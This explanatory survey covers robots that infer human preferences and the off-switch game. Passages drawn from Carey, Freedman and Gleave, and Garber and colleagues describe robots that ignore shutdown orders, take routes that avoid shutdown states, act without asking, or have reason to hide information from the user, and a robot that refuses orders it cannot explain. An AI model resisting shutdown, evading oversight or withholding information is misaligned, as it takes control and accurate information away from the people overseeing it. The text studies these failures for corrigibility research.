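No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads the robot to infer nearly correct preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result suggesting that it may not and another suggesting that it often does.

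The negative result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. However small the model's error, there is a possible human for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half its maximum. Hong and colleagues give the example of a robot that has seen a single action. People with one unusual set of preferences are a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around that one than the robot's model predicts. The interval can be so narrow that the model is almost perfect overall but badly wrong about the one action the robot has seen. They consider this unlikely in practice, since a person's oddities would have to coincide exactly with the robot's data.

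The positive result rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action varies smoothly with the weights. If increasing the reward for chocolate has made vanilla less attractive to someone, for instance, increasing it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\times\,\text{average error of the human model}$$

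Here $\tilde\theta$ is the robot's estimate, $\theta^*$ is the true set of weights, and $c$ measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and halving this error halves the bound.

They tested this with simulated biases in three grid environments and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the robot's model of the human. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these people, then gradually mixed its behaviour into the robot's near-optimal model of the human. As they mixed in more, the robot inferred the pad's location more accurately.

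That is encouraging, but every step in this test moved the model directly towards the correct one. A designer doesn't know what the correct model is, so fixing one fault may leave others in place or make them worse.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the error on a scale from 0, where the learned reward ranks all behaviour correctly, to 1. If the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world, the error can be 0.5 or more for some reward functions.

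Some rewards cancel out only at one discount rate. Suppose someone gets 990 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If she multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, the loss counts as 990 when she enters, so the visit is worth nothing. A robot that uses 0.98 counts the loss as 980 and values the visit at 10 points. With larger rewards, even a tiny error in the discount rate could produce a false value that outweighs everything else she cares about.

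Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best, which excludes rewards that cancel out in this way. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice. But few people have preferences like those of the visitor to the room, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. It is difficult, however, to limit the rewards without excluding the person's true preferences.

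They also prove that a small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the preferences the robot infers. Such a reversal may do little harm, because it can happen when someone barely cares about the outcome. A person who picks the gentle ride 50.1% of the time behaves almost the same as one who picks it 49.9% of the time, although their preferences are opposite. If the robot mistakes one for the other, the person loses almost nothing by getting the wrong ride, even though this is the largest possible error under the measure they use.

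### When the robot thinks the human is teaching

A robot can also be wrong about why someone acts. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who only pursues her goal, from a pedagogic human, who also tries to show the robot what her goal is. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot is pedagogic in this sense because it treats each placement as a signal, and it can build the wrong shape for someone who isn't signalling.

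Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. With a literal human, who doesn't teach, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one because its model of her is correct. And a literal robot does at least as well with a human who teaches it as with one who doesn't.

They then tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group only had to score well, while the other also earned points for a learner who would watch their route. The robots had to work out which colours were safe. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

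One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group behaved like the model of a teacher. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the real participants must also have differed from the model in other ways.

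Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pedagogic robot by estimating from the data how pedagogic people were. The best single estimate was halfway between the two models, and it predicted people's routes far better than either. But using this model did not make the robot any more accurate at inferring the safe colours.

They also prove that a model can predict people better and still be worse for working out what they want. In their example, each person has goal A or goal B and gives one of three signals. The three people with goal A give the first signal twice and the second once. The six with goal B give the second signal twice and the third four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly, and the other swaps the frequencies of the second and third signals for goal B. Only the second signal is ambiguous. The accurate model treats it as equal evidence for both goals, while the inaccurate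 one treats it as favouring B by two to one. Of the three people who give that signal, two have goal B.

The inaccurate model therefore gives the nine true goals a higher combined probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125. (The paper has an exponent of 3 where it should have 2, and using 3 would reverse the result.) The inaccurate model does better only because both models start from even odds, although twice as many people in the data have goal B. With the correct prior, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. The error in the model of the human had been offsetting the error in the prior, so correcting only the model of the human made the robot's conclusions worse.

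## What if the robot's model of human preferences is incomplete or wrong?

A robot can infer the wrong preferences from its user's orders even if it has an exact estimate of how often she makes mistakes. It can only choose among the preferences its designer allowed for, and hers may not be among them.

### A passenger who dislikes tolls

Suppose a car can take a fast road or a slow one. Arriving early is worth 2 points to its passenger, but on weekdays the fast road has a toll, which subtracts 4 points. She therefore values the slow road 2 points more on weekdays and the fast road 2 points more at weekends. She orders the better road 80% of the time, and the car's model includes this rate. But the model has no feature for tolls. It allows for only two kinds of passenger, those who always value the fast road 2 points more and those who always value the slow road 2 points more. It initially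 gives each kind a probability of 50%.

With one trip a day, she orders the slow road 4.4 times a week on average and the fast road 2.6 times. Each order changes the car's estimated odds that she prefers the slow road by a factor of 4, so a typical week multiplies those odds by about 12. After four weeks, they are typically above 20,000 to 1. The car then takes the slow road every day, including at weekends, and a single order for the fast road barely lowers the probability it assigns to her preferring the slow one.

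The car now picks the better road on five days out of seven (71%), while her own orders are right 80% of the time. She loses about 0.17 points per trip compared with blind obedience, but the car calculates that she gains 0.74. It obeys her on 63% of trips. If it had a feature for tolls, it would eventually obey her on 80% of trips and always pick the better road.

The car becomes so confident because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence against one kind of passenger raises the probability of the other, even if both predict her orders badly. As orders accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidate that predicts them best, so it can become narrow even when none of the candidates is right.

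Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the same problem in a robot arm that learns when people push it. Someone pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body. The arm has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also happens to bring it closer to the table, so it learns to stay close to the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the arm's uncertainty covers only which of its candidate objectives is correct, not whether any of them is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar criticism of assistance games, the family of models that includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It adds that if some human values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no true set of weights for the robot to find.

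### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues tested this by giving simulated robots the wrong number of features. Some were missing features the human cared about, and others had extra features that were irrelevant to her. All used the maximum likelihood estimate.

Robots whose preference models were missing features obeyed less than they would have with the correct model, and their autonomy advantage could be negative. Robots whose models had superfluous features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model. Their advantage was always positive and eventually reached the maximum.

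Superfluous features do little lasting harm because the robot's model can still represent the human's true preferences by setting the extra weights to zero. The robot can still learn these preferences, but it needs more orders because it has more weights to estimate. Until then, each extra weight gives it another way to explain an order as the best choice, which makes it more obedient.

A missing feature has the opposite effect. A robot never carries out a dominated order, meaning one that no set of weights could justify. With fewer features, more orders look dominated, so the robot may refuse an order that the human has an excellent reason to give. In the simulations, none of the ten actions is dominated for a robot that sees all ten features. On average, about 1.8 are dominated if it sees only three features, and about 4.5 if it sees only two.

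We can estimate how many features the robot can miss before obedience becomes the better policy. At a noise level of $\beta=2$, following the human's orders earns about 3.3 points per round, compared with 4.7 for always choosing the best action. A robot that sees seven of the ten features, and has learned their weights perfectly, earns about 3.9. With five features it does about as well as it would by obeying, and with four it earns about 2.9, so obeying is better. If the human were noisier, a robot that sees even fewer features could still do better than obeying.

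Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. The advice fits their simulations, where every feature varies independently. In a kitchen or on a road, features often vary together, which makes it harder for the robot to tell which one a person cares about.

### A reward function with the wrong sign

A robot's model of human preferences can include every relevant feature and still score one of them wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer may have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign.

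The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$ points, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows $\theta$, and the robot has to infer it from her orders. The robot has the right formula with 90% probability and $2+52\theta$ with 10% probability. It treats whichever formula it has as correct.

| | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
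| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot scores it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot always picks the risky action, since it scores that action at 2 or more whatever $\theta$ is. If $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50 points. The chance that the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is also 1 is 10% × 50% = 5%, so this case contributes −2.5 points to the expected value of the game. The human never gets more than 2 points in the other cases, so the game has a negative expected value however she plays. Her best strategy is to order whichever action is really better, which gives her an expected value of −1.05.

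Carey then adds a shutdown order, which the human can give after the robot has started on the risky course but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0 points. The faulty robot still expects at least 2 points from carrying on, so it ignores the order, and the human still loses 2.5 points on average from this case.

If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever it is ordered to, the human can get a positive expected value by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action, for 1 point, and a faulty one heads for the risky action and then shuts down, for 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she also orders the risky action when she knows it is safe, the expected value rises to 1.45.

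The theorem that guarantees a learning robot a non-negative advantage fails here because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct, so that its estimates of reward are right on average. The faulty robot's estimates are wrong on average. When it overrides the human, it expects to gain 53 points over the safe action, but the human loses 51.

More orders wouldn't help the robot either, because it considers only two values of $\theta$ and prefers the risky action under both. If it had also considered $\theta=-1$, its faulty formula would have given the right answer of −50, and it could have learned from her orders that this value fitted best. A robot that can give any feature a negative weight can correct a flipped sign in this way. Like the missing toll, the sign error is so harmful in Carey's game because the truth isn't among the robot's candidates.

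Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, but the chance of error doesn't have to be as high as 10%. With a loss of 50, the first game has a negative value whenever the chance of a sign error exceeds about 6%. Carey also argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause the same problem.

### When the robot can avoid the shutdown order

The hard-coded response works only if the human gets to give the order. Carey adds a route that lets the robot reach the risky outcome without entering any state where the human can order a shutdown. The faulty robot expects to gain from the risky action and knows that the human sometimes gives orders by mistake. Its only reliable way to avoid a shutdown is to take this route, so it does, and the 2.5-point loss returns.

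One possible fix is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The robot then no longer avoids shutdown orders, but it prefers shutting down to doing its job even when its formula for human preferences is right, so the human gets no work from it whether the formula is right or wrong.

Another approach is to give the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The robot is then indifferent to the order, so small side effects decide what it does. If a detour to avoid shutdown would slightly lower its reward, it stays within reach and the human can stop it. If the detour would slightly raise its reward, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour. If the robot is exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. A rule that it defers to the human on ties would make it defer whenever shutdown was possible, which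 defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved, and would prefer a small shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

### Obeying for a trial period

Milli and colleagues had already proposed a way for a robot to check its own features before it starts to override anyone:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. After each order, it works out the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone, and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate.
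3. At the end of the trial, it calculates the share of orders that passed the check.
4. If the share is clearly below 1, it goes on obeying for good. Otherwise it starts to act on the estimate from all the orders so far.

A maximum likelihood robot obeys every undominated first order, so if an order fails the check, no weights on the robot's features could justify it. If such orders should be rare under the correct model, frequent failures suggest that a feature is missing. (The paper says that *undominated* orders should be rare, which must be a slip.) A robot that uses the posterior mean sometimes overrides undominated orders too, so there is no such simple check for it.

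In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the robot that ran this test did better than the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The trial period is a special case of policy mixing, in which the robot obeys with some probability in each round and otherwise acts on its estimate. If the robot's model is correct and the probability of obeying shrinks to zero over time, the robot eventually reaches the full advantage. If its model is wrong, mixing only postpones the harm, so the test has to follow the trial period.

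Ten orders are enough to detect a robot that sees only two of the ten features, because nearly half of the actions look dominated to it. That share falls quickly as the robot sees more features. A robot that sees four features could easily pass a ten-order trial, even though the rough calculation above suggests it would do better to obey.

The test also needs a variety of options. The car with no feature for tolls would pass with a perfect score, even though it would start to ignore her at weekends after obeying for ten trips. It would pass because there are only two roads, and each is best for one of the two kinds of passenger in its model.

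Carey objects that the test checks for one kind of error and can miss others. Suppose a human can order a better or a worse action in every round and always orders the better one. The robot is wrongly programmed to record both as the same action, and whenever it decides to take that action, it performs the worse one. During the trial, the human orders this action every time, as the robot predicts, so the robot passes. It then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is to shut down, the robot ignores every shutdown order, even though its records show its actions matching the human's orders.

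However, the test would catch the sign error if Carey's first game were repeated. An order for the safe action is dominated under the faulty formula, so whenever $\theta$ was 1, the robot would fail the check and remain obedient. The test can find errors that make the human's orders look strange to the robot, but not errors in how the robot perceives the orders or carries out its own actions.

### Treating apparent noise as a warning

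Like the car on the mountain road, the toll-blind car has evidence that something is wrong, because only 63% of the passenger's orders agree with the preference it attributes to her, and it expects 80%. If it estimated her noise level as well as her preference, its estimate of $\beta$ would rise from 1.44 to about 3.8. She would look careless, though her orders are as accurate as before and the mismatch comes from the car's poor model.

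Several robots treat unexpected human behavior as a sign that their model of the person may be wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone flying through a room where a person is walking. The drone expects the person to walk straight to a known goal. At every step, it updates its probabilities for about ten noise levels, which represent how much the person's movement might vary from that expectation. If the person leaves the expected path, higher noise levels become more likely, so the drone predicts a wider range of movements and gives the person more room. It accepts only flight plans with an estimated collision risk of at most 1%.

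The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the adaptive drone's flight against each. For comparison, they simulated two drones with fixed noise levels, one very high (20) and one very low (0.1). When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, all three drones performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

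This drone predicts movement and takes no orders. Bobu and colleagues used the same idea to decide how much a robot arm should learn from a push. The arm compares the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. In the convention where a larger $\beta$ means more noise, its estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{2\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}{k}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push with the same effect, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose the arm's model includes only its height above the table. A push of 3 units downwards and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25, but pushing 3 units straight down would have changed the height just as much, with a squared size of 9. The extra 16 had no effect on height, so she was probably trying to change something else. If she pushes straight down, the difference is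 zero, and so is the estimated noise.

The arm then converts this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, using recordings of people the researchers had asked to correct a particular feature. If the probability is 20%, the arm changes its weights by a fifth of the usual amount.

Twelve people pushed the arm to correct it as it carried a cup. In some tasks the arm's model included the feature they had to correct, and in others it did not. When the feature was missing, the cautious arm ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than an arm that learned fully from every push ($p=0.001$). When the feature was included, there was no significant difference ($p=0.9991$). Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the cautious arm. But they didn't rate it significantly higher for understanding or completing the task. This makes sense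 because limiting what the arm learned from a push reduced unwanted changes but didn't teach it the missing feature.

### Where the warning fails

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The arm's model used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It combined 19 sets of weights on these features with nine noise levels. All the sets had the same overall size, so that a large weight could not offset a high noise level.

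When 12 people showed a robot arm how to keep a cup away from a laptop, the arm identified this preference with high confidence in 10 of the demonstrations. When they showed it how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference its model had no feature for, it gave every set of weights a similar probability and a high noise level. This result correctly warns that the model may be missing the preference being demonstrated.

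The warning failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the arm learned with high confidence to avoid the laptop. There was also a false alarm when people showed the arm how to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best way to do this is to lower the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the arm had the right feature. The arm identified the feature clearly only after combining all 12.

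Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. They also expect the method to work less well in robots with many features, because some combination of features will fit almost any single demonstration. This complicates the advice to err on the side of too many features. A robot with more features is less likely to lack the one that matters, but it needs more varied evidence to detect when that feature is missing.

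A robot that notices a poor fit still has to decide what to do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask the person, or disregard the correction and carry on with its task. The trial-period robot instead obeys. If the car disregarded every order it couldn't explain, it would be least obedient when its model was worst. Disregarding a push as evidence is safer if the arm still yields to the push at the time.

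### Asking about a feature, or adding one

Newer methods try to repair the model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table that has a laptop on it. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her distance from the laptop varies each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

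Their robot gives each feature its own noise level. It measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or did not matter. A language model supplies a prior for which features people are likely to care about in the task. The robot then names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns the final weights, it gives each set of demonstrations more influence on the features the person was attending to.

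Merker and colleagues report that these targeted questions recovered people's preferences better than random questions or more demonstrations, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot arm. The method assumes that every relevant feature is already on the robot's list, so it couldn't have helped the car learn about tolls. Because it treats low variation as a sign of careful attention, it might also overlook a feature that stayed constant only because the training scenes never tested it.

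A person can teach the robot a feature that isn't on the list by demonstrating it. In an earlier method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to beside it, and a neural network learns the feature from a few such movements. But moving the arm also changes many other things, such as its posture and its distance from the edge of the table.

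In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects. If she slides the laptop out of the way until the motion is acceptable, only the laptop can explain the change. They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and, next to it, a cup that the robot could ignore. When they taught by moving the robot, none of their models learned that the laptop was what mattered. When they taught by moving the laptop, a model with hand-designed inputs for the robot's position relative to each object learned nearly the right feature. Two models that were more flexible learned to avoid too wide an area, and the earlier method couldn't connect the feature with the laptop.

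These results come from three simulated scenarios, with five random seeds for each amount of teaching. Ngui and colleagues produced the lessons themselves and plan to study how other people would teach. Their robot also depends on someone noticing that it lacks a feature. For example, the toll-paying passenger would have to work out why her car keeps taking the slow road on Saturdays before she could teach it the missing feature.

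## What changes when human and robot know different things, or when asking has a cost?

Even a robot with a correct model can have good reason to act without asking a human who never errs. The off-switch game rules this out by assuming that the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth and that asking her has no downside. The first assumption fails if Rob has read that Alice's hotel is next to a building site and Alice hasn't. The second fails if she has to leave a meeting to answer him.

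### The file-deletion game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the first assumption and let each player see only part of the situation. The robot can still act at once, defer or switch itself off, and both players still receive the same payoff.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code for the job, which is either legacy code that works on 1.0 or modern code that works on 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't tell each other what they know. Running the code is worth:

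| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the robot always defers. A user on version 1.0 knows that the code is worth either 3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses to run it. On version 2.0 the code is worth either −1 or 5, which averages 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is therefore 1.

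Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when it has modern code. The user gives the same answers as before. Legacy code is worth 3 or −1, and modern code is worth 0 on version 1.0, where she refuses it, and 5 on version 2.0. The average is 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of policies.

The robot does better because the user's answers about legacy code are wrong on both versions. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. Her reasoning is perfect, but she can't see the code. Private information can therefore lead the robot to stop deferring even when the user's decisions contain no noise.

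### When one side can decide alone

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always defers. If the robot knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is one in which it never defers. In both cases, the better-informed player may lack some relevant information, as long as the other player lacks it too. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the human has all the relevant information.

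Communication can create either situation. If the robot could tell the user which code it has, she would allow only the two combinations that work. If the robot then always deferred to her, the average payoff would rise to 2. If she told the robot her version instead, it could get the same average payoff by deciding alone.

A robot that defers in the off-switch game gives the human the decision without the information needed to make it well. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a similar problem in systems that pass difficult cases to an expert. In its example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is right. One fact might come from a patient's vital signs and the other from the patient's spoken history. If the machine knows only the first fact, the expert knows only the second, and all four answers are equally likely, the machine and the expert are each right half the time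 on their own. Handing over the whole decision therefore gains nothing, but the machine is right every time if it asks the expert for the missing fact.

### A better-informed user gets fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show that giving either player more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach. But giving the human more information can make the robot defer less when she still knows only part of what it knows, even though it can always defer once she knows everything it knows.

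They demonstrate this with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version. If it is a 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she agrees. The robot's best policy is to defer on both types of code, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

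Now she learns to read the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but on version 1.1 the code is worth 0.5 on average, so she agrees, which is right for type B but wrong for type A. If the robot asks about type A code, the three versions now yield 0, −2 and 3, a total of 1. If it runs type A code without asking, they yield 1, −2 and 3, a total of 2. The robot therefore stops asking about type A but still asks about type B, which yields 0, 3 and 3. The average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33.

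Before the human could read the second digit, her refusals on version 1.1 protected her from type A code, so it was worth the robot asking about that code. Her better information would raise the average from 1 to 7/6 even if the robot kept deferring on both types. The rest of the gain comes from the robot acting on type A code without asking.

Knowing less can also make a robot defer less. In another example, a robot offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. The fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 points to a novice with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 points to an expert, since the robot sometimes adds new bugs. Only the programmer knows her skill. A robot that can tell the three amounts apart asks unless there are many bugs, while one that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. When there are some or many bugs, the fix is worth 0.5 points on average to an expert,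 but if asked, she would refuse because she would worry that there are few. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking.

### More messages, fewer questions

Limited communication can reduce deference too. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the robot sees one of three situations. If it can't send a message, it always defers. If it has two possible messages, it defers in two of the situations, using the message to say which one it sees, and acts alone in the third. That third situation can be almost certain to occur, so the robot hardly ever defers. With three messages, it can always defer again. (With the payoffs as printed, the robot with two messages could do equally well by always deferring and using one message for two situations. Raising one payoff by half breaks the tie, and the result then holds.)

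A robot can be more obedient when the human has more messages to choose from. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a robot that has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The human can only approve a proposed action or order a shutdown. The robot proposes the first action, and she orders a shutdown. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it does better by ignoring the order and proposing the other action in the next round. If the human can also say "wait", she will order a shutdown only when no action is worth taking, and the robot has no reason to ignore her.

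### People who don't read anything into a question

In the best policy for the file-deletion game, the robot asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from a question which code the robot has. Real people may not make that inference. Garber and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to think only one or two steps ahead about each other. They therefore also study a human who infers nothing from the robot's questions, and find that giving the human more information or the robot less can still make the robot defer less.

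With such a human, more information can make the outcome worse. Suppose type A code is worth −5, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and type B is worth 1, 3 and 3. The robot runs type B without asking and asks about type A. A user who sees only the first digit refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1, and the average payoff is 10/6. A user who sees the full number agrees on version 1.1, because the two types' values there, −2 and 3, average more than zero. But the robot asks only about type A, so agreeing on that version is always a mistake, and the average payoff falls to 8/6. A robot that could choose what she sees would have a reason to hide the second digit, even though its only goal is her benefit.

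Garber and colleagues don't establish how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. In their optimal policies, the human also gets a higher payoff when the robot defers less, so less deference isn't a loss in itself. It becomes one if the payoff omits something she cares about, such as being consulted before anyone deletes her files.

### A fee for asking

The second assumption is easier to relax. If each question costs the human $c$ points of time and attention, we subtract $c$ from the value of deferring, so the robot's incentive to defer falls from $D$ to

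$$D_c=D-c$$

Suppose, in the hotel example, that Alice never errs. When Rob is 60% sure that she wants the hotel, asking is worth 8 points more than booking at once, so he asks if the cost is below 8 points. When he is 90% sure, he doesn't ask if the cost is above 0.5 points. If he knows exactly what the hotel is worth, $D$ is zero and $D_c$ is $-c$.

Benavoli and colleagues prove this last case for their recipe-learning robot. If sending a message has any cost, a robot that is certain of a rational human's utility never defers to her, even though she would always answer correctly. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects her answer to be worth more than that cost.

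A fee also changes what happens as a robot learns. The robot that took readings from old bookings would have deferred forever to a human who never errs. With a fee of 0.15 points per question, its incentive to defer becomes:

| Readings taken | Human never errs | Human with $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −0.18 |

With the fee, the robot stops asking the perfect human after two readings and the noisy one after a single reading, instead of three. Any positive fee will eventually make the robot stop asking, because the value of the human's answer shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, while the fee stays the same.

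Benavoli and colleagues interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, and advise a human who values the switch not to penalise messages. But a penalty for messages only gives the robot a reason not to ask. It can book the hotel without asking and leave its switch working, which does no harm if the human never errs. The human also can't always remove the penalty. A designer could leave it out of the robot's calculation, but Alice would still have to leave her meeting.

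Freedman and Gleave make the same distinction. A robot that acts unasked but shuts down when told to is bypassing the human in the original game's terms, yet it still values her feedback. They consider it unclear whether to call such a robot corrigible. The alternative they describe, a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, would be so annoying that it would be nearly useless.

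They also point out that a robot has to trade off the total fee for its questions against the reliability of the answers. People judge long, complicated plans badly, so a robot that asks about a whole plan has to allow for more mistakes. Asking about one small step at a time makes the answers more reliable, but the number of questions, and so the total fee, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

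A fixed fee does have one desirable effect, which is that the robot asks about high-stakes decisions and not trivial ones. If everything at stake in the hotel decision were ten times larger, the benefit of asking would be ten times larger too, but the fee would stay the same. One of the methods in *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that assist people over a series of tasks, uses a rule of this kind. The robot asks when its estimate of the need to ask exceeds the cost of an interruption divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake is 20 times as costly as an interruption, the threshold is 5%.

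Waiting can also have drawbacks unrelated to the human's time. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether systems still defer to humans when several of them interact. A system that waits for approval may lose its chance to a rival that acts without consulting anyone. If each system expects this, systems that would defer on their own may all act without waiting.

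### A question that nobody expects to help

Private information and a penalty for asking can together prevent a question that would have been worth asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall, but the operator can't see this. To her, the grab is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Before any question, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is bad.

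She therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points. This is above zero, so if she decides from that estimate alone, she will let the robot go ahead when it asks. Asking loses 100 points, and the robot expects her to tell it to carry on anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the stack comes down.

If they had agreed that the robot would ask only when it had found a hazard, she would know from its question that the shelf is bad. She would stop the grab, and the pair would lose the 100-point fee instead of 840 points. The robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would stop it. Asking is still worthwhile for the pair, because 0.5 × 840 is well above 100. The agreement gains them 96 points, averaged over good and bad shelves.

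The failure occurs partly because the robot in Tong's game can only go ahead or ask. The robot in the off-switch game can also switch itself off. With that option, the warehouse robot could have prevented the accident without the operator's help. Tong also shows that the problem can fade over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from accidents or from the pattern of the robot's questions.

### When will a preference-learning robot shut down?

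The off-switch theorems concern whether a robot lets the human decide. *Human Control* asks when a robot that learns her preferences will shut down at the right times, whoever decides. It calls a robot shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would be better on average, given what the human knows. Such a robot may shut down without an order, and may ignore an order that is a mistake. Carey and Everitt prove that a robot which maximises the human's utility is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

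1. The robot's observations tell it her preferences with certainty.
2. The robot's own decision always determines whether it shuts down.
3. She never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The robot knows everything else that she bases her request on.

They acknowledge that these assumptions hold only in limited cases. The first fails for any robot that learns from a finite number of noisy orders, since its posterior can approach certainty but not reach it. The third fails if the human ever presses the button by accident. It can also fail when she is perfectly rational, as with the user on version 1.0 who refuses legacy code that would have worked. The fourth fails in the same game, because the robot doesn't know which version she has.

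Engineers have the most influence over the second condition, but it can also fail. For example, a robot may switch itself off while other programs continue the work it passed to them.

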